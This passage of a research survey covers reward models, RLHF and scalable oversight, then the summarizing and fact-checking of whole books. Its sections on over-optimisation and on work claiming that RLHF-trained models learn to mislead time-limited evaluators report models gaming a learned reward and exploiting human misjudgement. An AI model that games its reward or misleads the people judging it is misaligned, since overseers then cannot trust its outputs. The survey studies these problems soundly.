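| Spread of agreement | .54 | .35 | .74 |
| Random | .47 | .69 | .60 |
| Lowest agreement | −.13 | .29 | .09 |

The reward model that best predicted people's choices was much worse at tracking factual consistency than the one trained on the high-agreement set. The training sets were small and came from a single task, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. Still, a developer who discards contested comparisons to get cleaner data may be changing what the reward model rewards. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out low-confidence choices, or evaluators who agreed less with the others, did not make their reward model more accurate. Gooding and Mansoor suggest generating the easy comparisons automatically and having people judge the difficult ones.

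### Length bias and over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether their reward models could detect small changes to a summary. Evaluators made small edits to improve summaries, and the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time. A separate group of people chose the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

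The reward model did much worse on improvements that made a summary shorter, giving the improved version the higher score only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. (An appendix to the paper gives slightly different figures, 66.0% and 76.2%.) On improvements that made a summary longer, it did as well as people. Longer summaries are often better because they can cover more of the post, and the reward model had learned to treat length itself as a sign of quality.

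The smaller reward model also usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even on a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters aren't asking for advice. Most posts in the dataset came from forums where people do ask for advice, so the phrase had probably been a sign of a good summary during training.

Such errors might do little harm if the reward model only ranked summaries that people had written. But reinforcement learning trains a model to produce whatever scores highest, including summaries the reward model overrates. If this training goes too far, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several models against an early reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and having evaluators judge the summaries. The summaries improved with light training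 but got worse with more, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries with lower scores.

Mapping this curve in detail takes far more human judgements than most projects can collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human evaluators with a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to make 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those comparisons, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models while tracking the gold score.

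They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The gold score rose and then fell along these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (This β is not the penalty weight above.) Roughly, α is how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. With reinforcement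 learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty slowed the model's movement away from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so its effect was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculate that collecting new comparisons during training, and training a new reward model each time, should raise the final score if α and β stay the same from round to round.

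Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Adding a correction for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length is evidently not the only problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) pointed out that earlier work often took the reward model as given. The 2026 paper instead treats the amount of preference data and the permitted distance from the starting model as two separate budgets, which is closer to the choice a developer faces when deciding how many comparisons to buy.

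### When the evaluators are wrong

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model's choices were correct by definition. They note that in real training, evaluators may choose an output that only appears to be what they want, which is a second source of over-optimisation that the formulas leave out. A larger reward model, or one trained on more comparisons from the same people, would then learn the mistake more exactly.

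A confident tone is one cause of such mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of model outputs, including news summaries, while another group marked specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, and by much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request did.

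In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This alone proves little, because people may also hear good answers as more assertive, so the researchers checked a sample of the outputs for errors themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the output was assertive. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their count isn't neutral either, but the crowd workers' mistakes clearly varied with tone.

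If evaluators trust confident answers too readily, training on their choices should make models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found only preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs got similar quality ratings, but the models also differed in other ways.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training a model on human approval can make evaluators with limited time more likely to accept wrong answers. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found flaws in the training setup that they think account for much of the effect. When they corrected the flaws in the one setting they re-ran, training made the answers more accurate. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators,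 and they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

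## Whole books: summaries of summaries, judged one step at a time

Stiennon and colleagues could train a reward model on Reddit summaries because their evaluators had time to read every post, but people evaluating summaries of novels don't have time to read every book. Two papers from 2018 proposed splitting a task into parts small enough for a person to judge and having models help with the rest, an approach called decomposition. In 2021, Wu and colleagues tried it on whole books.

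### Proposals for tasks too large to judge

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person starts with a question too hard to answer alone, such as which of two transit system designs is better for a city. The person breaks it into subquestions (what would each design cost, and which passengers would it serve badly?), gives them to copies of an AI system, and combines the answers. The system then trains on the result, learning to give in one step the answer that the person and the copies reached together.

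At first the copies answer at random, so the system can only learn to answer questions the person can answer without help. Once it can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns to answer too. Nobody has to know the answer to the original question, but the person does have to know how to divide it and how to combine the answers to its parts.

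The same procedure could work for a source text that nobody has time to read. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a hundred-page design document and a question about its largest risks. The person can often think of useful subquestions without reading the document, and these lead to narrower ones, until each depends on a single fact that someone can look up.

Their experiments were much simpler than this, using five puzzles that a short program, rather than a person, divided into smaller problems. In one puzzle, the system gets a rule for rearranging 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many rounds. To find its position after 32 rounds, the program splits the problem into finding where the item is after 16 rounds, and then where an item starting from that position would be after 16 more. The system needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program to learn each puzzle,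 while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

So when a good way of dividing a task exists, a system can learn it from fairly few examples. The researchers say the puzzles provide no evidence on whether people can divide interesting real tasks. They are still optimistic, because organisations often achieve more than any member could alone, and because the copies don't have to work together efficiently. As long as a person with several copies does a little better than one copy, the system has something to learn from.

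Leike and colleagues applied the idea to judging and called it recursive reward modelling. A person first trains a model on a task they can judge. That model then helps them judge another model's work on a harder task, and the process repeats with still harder tasks. In the paper's example, a model writes a fantasy novel. The person can't read a whole novel for every judgement, so assistant models summarize the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge how well an assistant had done it.

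The list of jobs has to be complete. If no assistant looks at the dialogue, for example, training doesn't reward the novelist model for writing good dialogue, and the dialogue may get worse as other things improve. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose the list and another point out what is missing. They leave open whether an assistant's small mistakes would cause larger ones in the next model, or whether training could be set up to correct them.

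### One book through the tree

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of both proposals, with one large simplification. A program cuts up every book in the same way, so neither a person nor a model decides how to divide the task. The model was a version of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the passages had to be short for the model as well as for the evaluators.

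The program cuts an average book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens, at chapter breaks or blank lines where it can. The model summarizes each passage. The program then joins 10 to 13 consecutive summaries into a new text, which the model summarizes again. The joining and summarizing usually repeat twice more before a single summary is left. The table shows these steps for an average book. The number of summaries at the third level is an estimate, based on joining up to eight at a time.

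| Level | Text to summarize | Summaries per book | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| Second level | 10 to 13 passage summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| Third level | Up to 8 second-level summaries | About 3 | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | About 3 third-level summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense on its own, so the model also receives the preceding summaries from the same level. If they don't all fit, the program drops the earliest ones first. With a 600-token passage, there is room for about ten full-length summaries, which cover roughly 6,000 tokens of the book. When a character from the second chapter returns in the twentieth, the model will usually have no earlier information about them.

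The researchers collected demonstrations and comparisons from evaluators and trained the model on them much as Stiennon and colleagues had. One model handled every level, since the task is always to turn a text into a shorter one. Training began with passages from the openings of books, because evaluators can't do much with a second-level text made of bad summaries. It then moved to the "first subtree" (the opening 10 to 13 passages and the summary that joins them), and finally to the whole tree.

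Judging every summary in one tree would take longer than reading the book, because evaluators would have to read the whole book, passage by passage, as well as the summaries. The method saves time because evaluators judge only a sample of the steps, taken from many books, and each step takes about a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a book. The model then applies what it learned to the steps that nobody checked.

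### Judging a summary without the book

The researchers told evaluators to judge each summary only against the text the model had summarized. That text is a passage from the book at the lowest level and only the model's own summaries at higher levels. Someone judging the summary of a whole book reads at most about 1,150 tokens of those summaries, or roughly 1% of the book's length.

Evaluators judge a higher-level summary against the summaries it was written from, so repeating an error in those summaries counts as accurate. Suppose a passage summary wrongly says that a character drowns. An evaluator who follows the instructions will prefer a higher-level summary that repeats the drowning over one that correctly says the character survives, and the reward model will learn from that choice.

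Wu and colleagues write that evaluators would ideally judge each summary against the whole stretch of the book it covers, using the lower summaries for help and going back to the original whenever something looked contradictory or confusing. The reward for the final summary would then reflect how well it described the book. They think this might have helped with the build-up of errors. They chose the simpler version because their models could take in so little text, and because the alternative would have complicated their software and made the evaluators' work somewhat harder.

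Reinforcement learning also rewarded each summary based on that summary alone, so the model received no penalty for leaving out an early clue that the ending depended on.

Evaluators also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This makes judgements near the top of the tree less dependable than those at the bottom, at least until the lower summaries are good.

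The tree does make some errors easier to trace. If the final summary contains a surprising and fairly isolated fact, a reader can follow it down through the levels to the passage it came from. This works for a false statement but not for a missing event, because the summary then contains nothing to trace.

### The test on 40 books

To test whether judging the steps had produced good summaries of books, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers. Two evaluators read each book in full and each wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. The evaluators agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries was better.

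More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries scored no higher, but on average the human summaries were much better. The model's summaries often read like a list of events.

The evaluators most often complained that the model confused characters. *In an Instant*, for example, is narrated by Finn, a girl who dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In a summary that scored 2, her best friend Mo dies in the crash instead, and later appears at a wedding. Other summaries missed the point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. The model also gave too much space to early chapters and handled flashbacks badly.

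Summaries of non-fiction were generally rated higher. Only six of the 40 books were non-fiction, but all six ranked in the top 11 by average rating, and two of them took the top two places. One likely reason is that a chapter of history or argument usually makes sense by itself, while a reader of a novel's chapter needs to know who the characters are and what has already happened to them.

The researchers chose recent books so that the model could not have been trained on them. With older books, it sometimes relied on what it had learned in training, so a good summary of a famous novel is weak evidence that the method works. Given a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. Even with a new book, a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, it brought in characters from the original trilogy who don't appear in the prequel.

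Wu and colleagues also found that training on the first subtree did about as well as training on the full tree, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to save evaluators' time. The first subtree covers only the opening 10 to 13 passages, or 5% to 7% of an average book, so a model trained on judgements about the openings of books learned to summarize the rest too.

But the full-tree training did not go well, so its results were not hard to match. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why. They suggest the cause may have been poor input summaries at the higher levels, or the mix of training tasks. Only about a third of those tasks were passages, although passages make up nearly 90% of the steps in summarizing a book. They also could not rule out a bug.

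The project also tested whether comparisons are a better use of evaluators' time than demonstrations, a question Stiennon and colleagues had left open. The same trained evaluators produced both, for a 6-billion-parameter model that summarized passages from the openings of books. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each did clearly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, even without taking into account that comparisons are quicker to collect. It seems that a model first needs enough demonstrations to write reasonable summaries, and that after roughly 10,000 to 20,000 of them, comparisons improve it more than further demonstrations do. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with whole books because it would have taken too much of the evaluators' time.

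### How errors build up

Summaries of whole books scored well below summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues were not surprised, because the final summary contains errors from every level beneath it.

Suppose that an important fact has a 90% chance of surviving each step. There are four steps between the book and the final summary, so if the steps are independent, the chance that the fact reaches the end is

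$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

An evaluator who judges a single step sees the model keep 90% of the important facts. But the losses compound across steps, so someone who has read the book finds a third of those facts missing from the final summary. For 90% to reach the final summary, each step would have to keep more than 97%.

This gets worse with longer books, but slowly. Adding one level of summaries is enough for a book up to eight times as long, and it lowers the figure from 66% to 59%. Christiano and colleagues saw a milder version of the same effect in their puzzles, where accuracy fell slightly with each level because every answer relied on several answers below it.

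Some facts are more likely than others to reach the final summary. A death will probably be in every summary, but a clue in a detective story is supposed to look trivial when it first appears, so a good summary of that passage may well leave it out. If the clue has a one-in-five chance of getting into the passage summary and a 90% chance at each later step, it reaches the final summary about 15% of the time. Evaluators checking each step would find nothing wrong, because each summary covered what seemed important in its source text.

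An error can also become more significant as it moves up the levels of summary. For example, the model read a request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* as a marriage proposal. The next summary would probably have left out the dance, but a summary ought to keep a marriage proposal, and an evaluator higher up would have no reason to doubt it.

A theme spread thinly across a whole novel may be missing from every summary, even if every step is done well, because each passage contains too little of the theme to justify mentioning it in that passage's summary.

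Longer passages would prevent some misreadings by the model or an evaluator, such as the mistaken proposal, but they are harder to judge. The researchers came to wish they had started with shorter passages, because the reward model did not learn as well from the ones they used as it had from Reddit posts.

### Whether real tasks can be divided

Paul Christiano, who worked on iterated amplification and on the book project, argues that the amount of human data doesn't have to grow with the length of the book, or might grow only with its logarithm. A book twice as long requires more steps, but people only have to teach the model one kind of step. The result for the first subtree fits this argument, with the reservations above.

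Christiano expects that cutting up every book in the same way will produce worse summaries than training a model on the whole task, and he thinks in retrospect that the project should probably have gone straight to more complicated decompositions. For example, when a model reading the second chapter meets an unfamiliar character, it could ask who this is, and a model that has read the first chapter could answer. He also worries that if nobody finds better ways to divide tasks, work will become too large for people to judge. Developers would then have to train on whatever they can measure at the end, such as whether a plan earned a high reward, because nobody could tell beforehand whether the plan was good.

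A small test by Wu and colleagues suggests that asking questions helps. They took 100 questions about books and film scripts and added each one to every step of the tree, with an instruction to answer it or else summarize whatever was relevant to it. The final texts contained correct answers to 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The researchers graded the answers themselves, and many of the questions seemed to be paired with the wrong text. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to go through the whole book again for every question. But the ordinary summaries had left out information that was in the book because nothing marked it as important.

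The deeper doubt is whether tasks like this can be divided at all. Christiano and colleagues accept that solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They reply that the task only needs to be divided during training, and that the trained system can find its own way to do it. This doesn't help if the person and the copies never reach a good answer, because the system learns from that answer.

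Ought (2020), a non-profit research organisation, tested this with people in place of AI systems, as part of its work on "factored cognition", the idea of breaking thinking into small pieces that are easier to check and automate. The source texts were film reviews by Roger Ebert, each about a page long. For each review, an "expert" who had read all of it wrote a claim that was very probably true or very probably false, then argued for it using smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Without seeing the review, each judge looked at one step, such as a claim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true.

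At least four judges looked at every step. Each argument had about four steps and counted as valid only if all of them passed. Ought collected 49 arguments with enough judgements to analyse, 25 of them for false claims.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the passing mark and the way of combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. Other reasonable choices gave 59% and 55%, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Single-step arguments did nearly as well as longer ones, at 65%, and Ought could not tell whether the difference was real.

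Every step has to pass, so judges can easily reject a sound argument, much as facts easily get lost on the way up a tree of summaries. But the rule also lets a single judge group reject a false claim by spotting one bad step, an advantage that summarizing lacks. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it was willing to reject some true ones.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most false claims, they rated the claim more than 50% likely to be true on average. Ought looked at the false claims that passed at a moderate threshold and found that judges had usually failed to notice missing evidence. People who evaluate summaries also have trouble noticing omissions.

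Scattered evidence also caused problems. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature people in their twenties. Details throughout the review made this clear (one character was a college graduate), but no short quotation did. In another review, a paragraph as a whole suggested that the film was good, though no single sentence did.

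Ought called the experiment exploratory. The second expert could use only quotations and could not explain what was wrong, and some of the claims were ambiguous. Ought expected larger arguments and better instructions to help, and hoped eventually to judge claims about whole collections of books. But these texts were only about a page long, and people who had read them chose the evidence, so the same problems would probably be no smaller in a novel.

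### Models that can read the whole book

Models no longer need books split into short passages. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, note that Google's Gemini can reportedly take in up to 2 million tokens, nearly a thousand times as many as the model Wu and colleagues used. A model that reads a novel in a single pass has the whole chapter available when someone asks to marry the heroine, and it can't lose facts in intermediate summaries because it doesn't write any.

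A model may not use all of a long text equally well. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) had several models summarize sets of documents, or articles split into sections. The summaries were generally more faithful to the documents or sections at the beginning and end than to those in the middle.

Wan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o would write more faithful summaries if it worked in smaller pieces, so that no piece was in the middle of a long text. In hierarchical merging, the approach Wu and colleagues had used, the model summarized each document separately and then merged the summaries. In incremental updating, it kept one summary and revised it after each new document. On all five collections, both methods gave less faithful summaries than simply asking the model to summarize everything at once. Incremental updating tended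 to produce a summary of either the first document or the last.

Each set had five or ten documents or sections, and even the longest sets averaged about 7,600 words, much shorter than a book and short enough for GPT-4o to read at once. Merging therefore had little benefit and could still introduce errors. The researchers did not tune their prompts carefully, and they measured faithfulness with an automatic checker that matched human verdicts only 63% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The finding is a good reason not to split a text that a model can read at once, but it is weaker evidence about texts close to the model's limit.

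Ou and Lapata worked with texts of that length: 194 books published after 2022, averaging 133,000 tokens, and 151 sets of US court documents, averaging 156,000. They used two Llama 3.1 models, which can take in 128,000 tokens. They acknowledge that merging summaries can amplify a model's inventions, and tried to prevent this by giving the model passages from the source text at each merge. In some versions the passages replaced the lower-level summaries, while in others the model received both and used the passages as evidence.

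On nearly every measure, some version of merging with source passages scored best, ahead of both plain merging and a single pass. The version that most often scored best gave the model the lower summaries and key sentences that a separate program had picked out. According to Ou and Lapata, the summaries helped to cover the whole text and the passages kept the result faithful. Similarly, Wu and colleagues had wanted their evaluators to go back to the book when a summary looked doubtful.

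The single-pass summaries were at a disadvantage in this comparison because the researchers had to cut off any text over the limit. The scores also came from five automatic measures. Three compared a summary with one written by a human expert. The other two compared it with the source text, which favours a summary written directly from source passages. Both studies used models from 2024, and stronger ones have appeared since, so merging and a single pass may compare differently now.

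A model that reads the whole book at once doesn't produce the short intermediate summaries that let a person judge each step of a tree in minutes, so the evaluator has to check the final summary against the entire book. A developer could still build a tree just to help the evaluator, much as Leike and colleagues proposed for their fantasy novel. But if merging makes summaries less faithful, the tree may contain more errors than the summary it is meant to check, and when the two disagree, the evaluator will have to open the book to see which is right.

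## New novels: checking book summaries claim by claim

Wu and colleagues divided the book so that evaluators could judge each step against a short text. A person or a model can also divide the summary into separate statements, called claims, and the evaluator then checks each one against the book. The evaluator still has to know the whole book or search it. But instead of answering one vague question, whether the summary is accurate, they answer about twenty narrower ones that mostly have a definite answer.

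### How models do now

Models still make many mistakes about book-length texts. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports sentence-level faithfulness scores between 0.151 and 0.674 for several models' summaries, far below what models achieve on short texts. Sentences unrelated to any of the source's key facts scored worst. Scores per sentence tend to be lower than scores per claim because one sentence can make several claims. If a sentence makes three claims, each with an independent 85% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 61%.

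*LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models can tell a sound summary of a long text from a faulty one. It used 600 summaries, half of them containing errors, of texts about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. The texts were stretches of Chinese novels and runs of chapters from English books. A model's score is the average of the share of sound summaries it passes and the share of faulty ones it catches, so guessing earns 50%. Between the shortest texts and the longest, DeepSeek-v4-flash's score rose from 78.5% to 83%, while GPT-5.2-chat's fell from 78.5% to 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 75.5% to 67%.

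Only 100 of the summaries cover the longest texts, so each of those scores could be off by eight or nine points. Stronger models have also come out since. Many of the faulty summaries are human summaries that a model rewrote to include deliberate mistakes, so the results don't measure how often ordinary summaries go wrong. But they show that models are still unreliable at checking summaries of novels. Some models flagged correct sentences because the wording differed from the novel's, or proposed a "correction" identical to the original.

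### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a summary of a novel contains this sentence: "After her brother drowns, Marta sells his boat and moves to Lisbon, where she opens a school for sailors." In the book, she gives the boat to a neighbour, and the school is for sailors' children. The sentence splits into four claims, each worded to make sense on its own.

| Claim | What happens in the book | Verdict |
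|---|---|---|
| Marta's brother drowns. | He drowns. | Faithful |
| Marta sells her brother's boat after his death. | She gives it away. | Unfaithful |
| Marta moves to Lisbon after her brother's death. | She does. | Faithful |
| Marta opens a school for sailors in Lisbon. | The school is for their children. | Partly supported |

The best-known automatic version of this procedure is *FActScore* (2023), which researchers first used on biographies. One step extracts "atomic facts", short statements that each contain a single piece of information, and another checks each fact against a source of knowledge. The score of an output y is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts:

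$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

A_y is the set of facts in y, C is the source of knowledge (here, the novel), and the bracket counts as 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Partial support earns no credit, so the sentence about Marta scores 2/4, or 0.5. But if the last claim were split into "Marta opens a school in Lisbon" and "the school is for sailors", the same sentence would score 3/5, or 0.6. Scores are therefore comparable only when the same procedure has split every summary.

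*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. All three can fail in novels, where characters lie, narrators contradict themselves, and a character's death matters more than who owns a boat.

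### Agreement on small units

Evaluators can also give the whole summary one rating instead of splitting it into claims. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of those summaries. Of the 44 papers that included one, 37 asked evaluators to judge the whole summary at once.

The researchers then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories and some of biomedical articles. In the first, three people rated each whole summary for faithfulness. In the second, three people judged every clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of clauses that passed. The table shows the typical spread (standard deviation) of the three people's scores on a 100-point scale. For the summaries in the last row, the researchers had stopped the models from copying long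 phrases from the article.

| Source texts | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, less copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both approaches ranked the summarizing systems in the same order, but judging clauses gave more precise estimates from the same number of summaries. This is partly because a mistake on one clause of a 25-clause summary moves the score by only four points, whereas one person's general strictness can move an overall rating much further.

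Overall verdicts also tend to be lenient. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked whether people who call a summary faithful mean that every sentence in it is right. They took four existing collections of summaries with human verdicts and had five language models judge each sentence. They then combined each model's judgements in two ways, by averaging them and by a strict rule that one bad sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The human verdicts followed the average more closely than the strict rule for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

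All five models flagged 2% to 40% of the human-approved summaries, depending on the collection, though not necessarily for the same sentence. When a person rechecked samples of the sentences that all five had flagged, between 50% and 89% were wrong. The samples were small, with 10 to 28 sentences each, and the summaries averaged only two to eight sentences. Still, an evaluator who misses errors in a three-sentence summary will probably miss more in a page about a novel.

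A clause-by-clause average is lenient in the same way, since a summary with one disastrous error among 25 clauses scores 96%. The average is fine for comparing two systems, but someone who wants to rely on a particular summary needs the list of verdicts to see which clause failed.

### Checking a sample of the claims

Judging every clause takes time, so Krishna and colleagues tested how much evaluators could skip. They kept a random half of the completed judgements for each summary and compared the resulting scores with the full ones. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between 0.78 and 0.89. Ignoring ties, checking half the clauses put a pair of summaries in the same order as checking them all 89% to 94% of the time. The spread between evaluators rose by 30% to 40%. For the biomedical articles, checking 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a wider spread than rating the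 summary as a whole.

The correlation is partly built in, because the half is part of the full set it is compared with. Krishna and colleagues also warn that sampling may fail when summaries have very few errors, which was not true of the systems they tested. If a summary makes 23 claims and two are wrong, an evaluator who checks 12 at random will miss both errors 22% of the time. If only one is wrong, the evaluator will miss it almost half the time. So sampling works for measuring a system across many summaries, but as the system improves, it becomes a less reliable way to confirm that any one summary is free of errors.

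Sampling also doesn't reduce how much evaluators have to read. Nearly all the evaluators in a follow-up questionnaire said they had to read the whole source text before judging, even though these texts were only a few thousand words long.

### Readers who had already finished the book

To avoid the time needed to read whole books, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. They bought electronic copies of 26 books that these readers had listed. The books averaged 121,000 tokens.

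Like Wu and colleagues, they wanted books that the models could not know from training, so they asked for ones published in 2023 or 2024. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared two models' summaries of famous books written from the full text with summaries written from memory. Model judges usually preferred the ones from the full text, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, the ones from memory often won. (The list in *FABLES* isn't perfectly clean, since it includes one book from 2020 and one from 2022.)

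Each of five models summarized every book in pieces and merged the results, and GPT-4 split the merged summaries into 3,158 claims. Each reader saw the claims for their book next to its searchable full text. They labelled every claim, explained the label and quoted evidence, then commented on the summary as a whole. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200. The whole project cost $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim, and each claim took a little over five minutes. Paying people to read the books first would have roughly doubled the hours, assuming they read as fast as Wu and colleagues' evaluators.

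| Model | Size of the pieces (tokens) | Faithful | Unfaithful | Partly supported | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 2% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 5% | 16% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 11% | 13% | 4% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 11% | 17% | 3% |

Claude 3 Opus could read most of the books in one piece, which may explain some of its lead. But GPT-4 Turbo also worked with very long pieces and did no better than GPT-4, which read each book a few pages at a time. The figures for Claude 3 Opus cover 24 books because it did not merge the summaries of the other two books.

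A high rate per claim still leaves few summaries free of errors. If 91% of claims are faithful and a summary has 23 of them, then about one summary in nine should have no mistakes, assuming that mistakes are independent. In fact, an appendix to the paper counts only four wholly faithful summaries out of 130, and none of the four was by Claude 3 Opus. (A footnote gives the number as five.)

Kim and colleagues could afford a second reader for only two of the books. The two readers agreed on 91% of 115 claims, but most claims were faithful, so two people assigning the same mix of labels at random would have agreed about 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual readers were very consistent, giving the same label in all 46 cases where the first and last summaries they judged made the same claim in different words.

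The researchers also sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by type. The largest group, 39%, misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and 32% got an event wrong. In Mixtral's summary of the fantasy novel *Divine Rivals*, a young journalist's father presses him to join the family business, but in the book the father bribes people to get him the job he wants. Evaluators needed indirect reasoning to refute half the errors, because no passage in the books directly contradicted them.

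### Reading less of the book

Most people can't easily ask someone who has read the novel. They could instead have software find the passages relevant to each claim and check the claim against only those passages, an approach known as extract-then-evaluate.

Krishna and colleagues tested a mild form of this with people. They planted errors in 50 clauses from human-written summaries of science fiction stories, left another 50 unchanged, and asked evaluators to say which were faithful. Some evaluators saw the story with no highlighting, while others saw it with highlights on sentences that either the researchers or the best available program had marked as relevant to the clause.

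| Hints | Accuracy | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| From the program | 92% | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| From the researchers | 92% | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Hints made no difference to accuracy and little to the overall time. They sped up checking for the first few clauses, before the evaluators knew the story well. So they might be more useful to someone who checks only a few claims about each source text, though that person would also be the most likely to miss the context. Evaluators complained that hints were least useful when a clause was wrong. A true clause usually has a passage that supports it, but to reject a false one they had to search the whole story and find no support.

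Software has the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues had models check 723 claims about seven of the books. The readers had called 69 of these claims unfaithful and 654 faithful. The table gives each checker's F1 score on the unfaithful claims, which combines the share of unfaithful claims it caught with the share of its flagged claims that were unfaithful. A perfect checker would score 1, and one that flagged every claim would score 0.17.

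| What the checker read besides the claim | Checker | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.17 |
| Five passages found by keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 |
| The readers' own quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 |
| The whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.39 |
| The whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 |

The five passages made up about 1% of an average book, and GPT-4 Turbo did much worse with them than with the whole text. Even quotations chosen by someone who knew the book helped little. They were short and full of pronouns, so a checker often couldn't tell who "she" was. A claim about a theme can also depend on the entire novel. Ought's judges had much the same problem with quotations from film reviews.

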